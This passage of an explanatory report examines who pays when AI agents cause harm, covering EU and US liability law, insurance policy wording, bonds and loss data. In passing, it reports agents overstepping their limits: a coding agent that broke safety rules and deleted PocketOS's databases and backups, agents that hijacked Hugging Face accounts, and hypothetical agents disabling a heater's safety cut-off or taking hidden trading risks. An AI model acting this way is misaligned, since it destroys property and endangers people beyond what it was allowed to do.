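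Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. The recitals apply this test to the whole period of the manufacturer's control. If research reveals a harm that develops slowly while a developer is still running the product, the developer would find it hard to argue in its defence that nobody knew of the harm at launch.

A claimant has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation also expires ten years after the product went on the market. If a product went on sale in January 2027, someone who learned all three facts in January 2030 could sue until January 2033, but someone who learned them in November 2036 would have only two months. If a personal injury emerges too slowly for the victim to sue within ten years, the right lasts 25 years,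 which in this example is until January 2052. A substantial modification, which can be a software update, starts a new ten-year period.

### A code change, a trading loss and a psychological injury

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, so whether a bad code change can lead to a claim depends on whom it harms and how.

| What the bad code does | Compensation under the Directive? |
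|---|---|
| Takes the deployer's engineers 12 hours to repair | No |
| Deletes a company's customer records | No, because the data are professional |
| Deletes a person's family photos | Yes, unless they can recover the photos at no cost |
| Lets a thief empty a person's bank account | Probably not, because the loss is purely economic |
| Disables a heater's safety cut-off and burns down a home | Yes |

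Where compensation is due, the company that sells the program counts as its manufacturer even if an agent wrote the code. A claim against the agent's developer would be harder. Source code alone isn't a product under the Directive, so the claimant would probably have to show that the agent itself was defective and caused the damage.

The Directive also protects volunteers from liability for open-source software they share outside any commercial activity. A company that builds that software into a product it sells can be liable for defects in it. Volunteers therefore don't have to pay for a fire that patch A causes in someone's home, but they can't get compensation for the hours they spend repairing the patch.

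A client who loses $50,000 because a trading agent took a hidden risk has no claim under the Directive, even if the agent was defective. The client would have to rely on a contract, financial regulation or national fault-based liability law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make some fault-based claims easier to prove, through disclosure of evidence and a presumption of causation. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so the ordinary national rules still apply.

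A psychological injury can qualify if it is medically recognised and certified. Loneliness or a lost skill would not be enough by itself. Even with a diagnosis, the cause may be hard to establish. If 2 in 1,000 people develop a disorder each year without using a chatbot, and 3 in 1,000 comparable users do, the chatbot accounts for about one in three of the users' cases. On this evidence alone, there is a one-in-three chance that the chatbot caused a particular user's disorder, and a court might well decide that this is too low to make it the likely cause. The conversation logs could strengthen or weaken the case, and the court can order the developer to disclose them.

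### Liability for what an AI tells people

Other laws apply when the harm comes from a false statement. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich (LG München I, 2026) held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results. The overviews had described a publisher as known for dubious practices and linked it to firms it had no connection with.

German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that a Munich court didn't extend this protection to the overviews because Google's system had written them in its own words and had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue for those claims. The court also rejected the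 argument that users can check the sources, because readers have little reason to check an answer that seems complete.

That reasoning could help a customer who relies on a support agent's wrong answer after the ticket has closed. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts such a case in Canada, where Air Canada refused a discount its chatbot had promised and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline as responsible for its chatbot's answers as for its website.

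Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, takes the Munich ruling to mean that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is liable for the system's output. The ruling is narrower than that, because the court granted a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each repetition, and did not order compensation. Security Management reports that Google will appeal, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to consider a related case from Hamm.

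The Munich court also left open whether Google would have been liable before anyone complained. The publishers had complained on 2 February, and a similar overview still appeared on 10 February. If liability begins only with a complaint, people harmed before anyone notices the error bear the cost themselves.

### Developer or deployer in the United States

In October 2026, the US administration turned to liability as an alternative to new AI safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October, the government's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy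 any harm, but did not specify the penalties.

The law behind this policy is unsettled. There are few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on who pays when the developer's training and the deployer's instructions both shaped what an agent did. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the databases and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. The agent broke safety rules, but its access token also had too many permissions, so the deployer could blame the agent's behaviour and the developer could blame the permissions.

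Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent like a human agent of whoever deploys it. Otherwise, a company could avoid liability by replacing its staff with AI. The argument is strong for claims by customers and other outsiders, who usually know which company they dealt with but not which model it used. But if the deployer pays every claim and its contract with the developer prevents it from recovering the money, the developer has little reason to train the agent more carefully.

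Joint and several liability is one solution, and the EU Directive uses it when several businesses are liable for the same damage. Suppose a court finds a developer 70% responsible for a $100,000 loss and a deployer 30% responsible, but the deployer is bankrupt. If each pays only its own share, the victim gets $70,000. With joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from the developer, which must then try to recover $30,000 from the deployer. The victim no longer has to wait while the two companies argue about their shares, but a company that can pay may have to cover the share of one that can't.

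Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026) counts more than 1,500 AI bills so far in 2026, of which states adopted 280, most commonly on deepfakes. A California law in force since January 2026 is more relevant to agents because it bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute the cause or blame each other, so the law doesn't decide who pays.

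The federal government is trying to limit state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order called for challenges to those that conflict with federal policy, and the Justice Department set up a task force the next month to bring these challenges. But ordinary negligence and product liability law is also mostly state law, so the administration is relying on state law to make AI developers careful while challenging some of the states' attempts to do the same.

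Several lawsuits could clarify who is liable. Job applicants are suing Workday, which supplies hiring software, to hold it liable for alleged discrimination in screening. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* notes that the case won nationwide certification as a collective action in May 2025. This lets applicants sue together but doesn't decide whether Workday is liable. The solar installer Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million over allegedly false claims in AI Overviews.

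Consumer protection law may be better suited to losses too small for anyone to sue over, such as a refund that a support agent wrongly refused. A New Mexico court recently ordered Meta to pay a civil penalty of $25 billion for more than 43 million violations, or about $580 each. The case concerned social media, and Meta says it will appeal. Charging a penalty for each violation could also make many small losses expensive for a deployer, although civil penalties don't necessarily go to the people who suffered the losses.

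### When the firm cannot pay

Winning a lawsuit is of little use if the defendant can't pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that firms that can't pay for all the harm they might cause are also less careful, because a firm can't lose more than it has.

Suppose a supplier's software has a 5% chance of causing $10 million of harm to outsiders. Extra checks cost $150,000 and cut the chance to 1%. They prevent an average of $400,000 of harm, so they are worth running. But if the supplier has only $1 million to lose, the checks save it an average of just $40,000. The checks would pay for themselves only if the supplier had at least $3.75 million to lose.

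The problem is slightly smaller if the supplier is liable only when careless. A supplier that runs the checks is then not liable, even for the remaining 1% chance of harm. The checks save it 5% of what it could lose, so having $3 million at stake is enough to make them worth running.

A judgment-proof firm may also sell products that shouldn't be on the market. If the unchecked software earns the supplier $100,000 before damages and causes $500,000 in expected harm, the supplier expects to pay $50,000 in compensation and keep the other $50,000. The victims bear the remaining $450,000 of expected harm.

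Delay can make a firm judgment-proof even if it is rich today. A supplier with $5 million would run the checks if claims arrived at once. If claims arrive later, and its owners expect to take out the profits or close the company first, they have much less to lose. The EU Directive lets member states use compensation schemes when the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists. Such a scheme would pay the victims, but it would make suppliers more careful only if their contributions depended on how risky their products were.

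### Compulsory insurance

A government can require suppliers to insure against the harm they might cause, as many countries do for drivers. If a supplier has to buy $10 million of cover, victims can be paid up to that amount even if the supplier goes bankrupt. Whether the supplier also runs the checks depends on what the insurer can see. The table leaves out the insurer's costs.

| | Insurer can verify the checks | Insurer cannot verify them |
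|---|---|---|
| Premium with the checks | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Premium without the checks | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Supplier's gain from the checks, after paying for them | $250,000 | −$150,000 |

Compulsory insurance can make matters worse if the insurer can't verify the checks. A supplier with $5 million would have run the checks without insurance, but it has no reason to run them once the insurer covers every loss. The usual remedy is to make the insured supplier pay the first part of each loss. Here that part would have to be at least $3.75 million, which is more than a small supplier has. The $500,000 premium would still help by driving out the software that earns only $100,000.

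Detailed records of what agents do would help insurers. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing insurance from the agent's task and the record of its actions. But such records are often poor today. The Casualty Actuarial Society calls the audit trail thin in two incidents involving the agent OpenClaw, and notes that agents don't always behave the same way twice.

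Insurers also worry about many customers using the same model. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the risks are unrelated, it can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. If a single fault in a shared model would cause all the claims, it can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion of claims in the other. Claims average $100 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer could look very profitable for decades and then be unable to pay.

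An executive at the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), argues more optimistically that explicit AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. For catastrophes, the report suggests a mutual fund among frontier developers, bonds whose investors bear part of the loss, or government support. AIUC certifies and insures AI agents, so it would benefit if the market grew.

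If a government made insurance compulsory before insurers were willing to sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban. A government could more easily begin with harms that insurers already understand, such as fires and injuries from defective devices.

### Bonds posted in advance

A bond is money that a firm sets aside before it starts work and loses if it causes a specified harm or fails to do what it promised. A 1977 US law requires coal companies to post a bond before they can get a permit for a surface mine. The regulator releases the bond in stages as the company restores the land, and keeps part of it until the new vegetation has lasted five years, or ten in dry regions.

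Unlike insurance, a bond puts the supplier's own money at stake, so nobody has to watch how careful the supplier is. In the example with $10 million of potential harm, a bond of $3.75 million would be just enough to make the checks worthwhile. But if the supplier had no other assets, the victims would still lose most of the $10 million.

Bonds are expensive when harm takes a long time to appear. Suppose the supplier's capital costs 10% a year and earns 4% while it is in the bond. Holding $3.75 million for a year then costs $225,000. Adding $150,000 for the checks brings the total to $375,000, slightly less than the $400,000 of harm the checks prevent. If the faults take two years to appear, the total rises to $600,000, which is more than the harm prevented.

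A small supplier without $3.75 million could pay a surety company to guarantee the bond. The surety would then bear most of the loss and, like an insurer, would have to check how careful the supplier was. The supplier's own promise to pay is even weaker. Some US states accepted such promises from large coal companies, and three of the largest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

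Bonds suit mining better than they suit most uses of agents, because mined land will need restoring and engineers can estimate the cost. An agent may never make an error, and the cost of one could range from a few hours' work to millions of dollars.

Researchers have proposed similar schemes for agents. Fortune (2026) describes one called ARS, in which a supplier must post collateral before its agent can use a customer's money, and escrow holds the supplier's fee until someone has verified the work. If the fee were released on delivery, it would not account for delayed costs, just as a score given at the merge does not. An operator can also abandon an agent's online identity after causing harm and start again with a new one. In *Insured Agents*, Hu and Chen (2025) propose tying collateral to the agent's identity, with insurance as a complement. Abandoning the identity would then cost the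 operator money, but the collateral would have to stay in place for as long as harm could still appear.

### One late claim under two kinds of policy

Even an insured supplier may have no cover for a late claim. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy period, whenever the claim arrives. A claims-made policy covers claims that the supplier receives and reports while the policy is in force, and often excludes work done before a set "retroactive date". General liability policies in the US are usually occurrence policies, while cyber and professional liability policies are usually claims-made.

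Suppose an agent disables the safety cut-off in a heating program in March 2027. A house burns down in February 2028. In November 2029, investigators trace the fire to the program and the owner claims against the supplier. Policies run from January to December, and either kind would normally cover fire damage.

| What the supplier did | Occurrence policy for 2028 | Claims-made cover in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
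| Renewed the same cover every year | Covered | Covered |
| Stopped buying insurance after 2028 | Covered | Not covered, unless it bought extra time to report claims |
| Changed insurer in January 2029 and accepted that month as the retroactive date | Covered | Not covered |
| Accepted an AI exclusion from January 2029 | Covered | Not covered |
| Accepted an AI exclusion for 2028 only | Not covered | Covered |

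The supplier was insured in March 2027 in every row, but that alone does not trigger payment under either kind of policy. Payment depends on the wording in force at the time of the fire or at the time of the claim.

Occurrence cover protects victims better against delay, but the insurer must set one premium for claims that may arrive many years later. Claims-made cover lets the insurer change the price and terms each year, which is attractive when the technology changes quickly. The supplier then bears the risk that cover will be expensive or unavailable by the time a claim arrives.

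Someone harmed by a defective product in the EU may be able to sue nine years after it went on the market. If the supplier closed in the third year and had only claims-made insurance, the claim might not be covered. A compulsory insurance law would therefore have to require either occurrence cover or a reporting period that lasts as long as the liability.

Neither policy would normally pay for patch A's 12 hours of repair if the deployer's own engineers did the work. Liability insurance covers claims by other people, not the cost of correcting the firm's own work.

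### New wording in 2026

Many existing policies neither mention nor exclude AI, which the industry calls silent cover. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports AIUC's estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from conventional policies not designed for them. Insurers may therefore owe money for risks they never priced. They have begun to rewrite their policies, but in different ways.

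| Type of policy | Recent change | What it could mean for a late agent error |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Since January 2026, a standard US form lets insurers exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims from generative AI | A fire that an agent's code caused may not be covered |
| Directors' and professional liability | Major insurers sought approval for exclusions, some covering any use of AI | A client's financial loss may not be covered |
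| Cyber | Leading insurers added wording that expressly covers AI-related security failures and deepfake fraud | A security hole may be covered, often up to a low limit |

Salangsang warns that a company with $5 million of cyber insurance might have only $500,000 of cover for an AI claim. Insurers also tend to write cyber policies on the assumption that an intruder caused the loss. When a company's own agent deletes its data using valid credentials, as happened at PocketOS, there is no intruder, so the policy may not cover the loss. The same could be true when an agent introduces a fault during its assigned work and the fault causes a loss months later.

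Insurers are still changing the wording of AI clauses in their policies. According to Claims Journal, many insurers became more cautious after agents from OpenAI hijacked user accounts at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Michelle Worrall, who directs insurance products at the cyber insurance firm Resilience, expects AI clauses to change "all the time". Under a claims-made policy, each change can also affect coverage for undiscovered errors that an agent has already made.

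The US law firm Fenwick points out that insurers can reduce cover without adding an exclusion, for instance by reading existing terms more narrowly. The customer may find out only when it makes a claim. Before renewal, a deployer could ask its insurer to state in writing how the policy would treat a specific late failure, such as a fault that its agent introduced two years ago.

### What the loss records leave out

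Insurers need data on past losses to set premiums, but the records of AI losses are poor. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, yet AI isn't among the top 20 causes in the insurer Allianz's analysis of claims. Allianz explains that many AI losses are recorded under other labels, such as cyber or product liability, and that most insurers aren't yet set up to track them.

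Public records have similar gaps. Companies that deploy AI barely appear so far in a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, according to Sellers (2026) in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*. But a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and others, which counted more than 700 US lawsuits over generative AI from 2020 to 2025, found that deployers carry most of the risk (Risk & Insurance, *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*, 2026).

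The two findings are compatible, since deployers may carry risks that haven't yet led to lawsuits, or may absorb the losses themselves. Deepfakes and copying are also easier to notice than a fault that appears a year after an agent wrote the code. The number of lawsuits counted depends on what researchers include, since one count is almost three times the other. Neither count is a sound basis for estimating how often agents cause late losses.

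A larger collection of incidents wouldn't necessarily help. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analyses 962 cases from the AI Incident Database, which people compile from news reports. Few journalists would report a 12-hour repair or a support customer who quietly gave up. Insurers are better placed to collect this information, because customers have to describe a loss to get paid. They could record whether each claim involved an agent, when the agent acted, and when the loss occurred.
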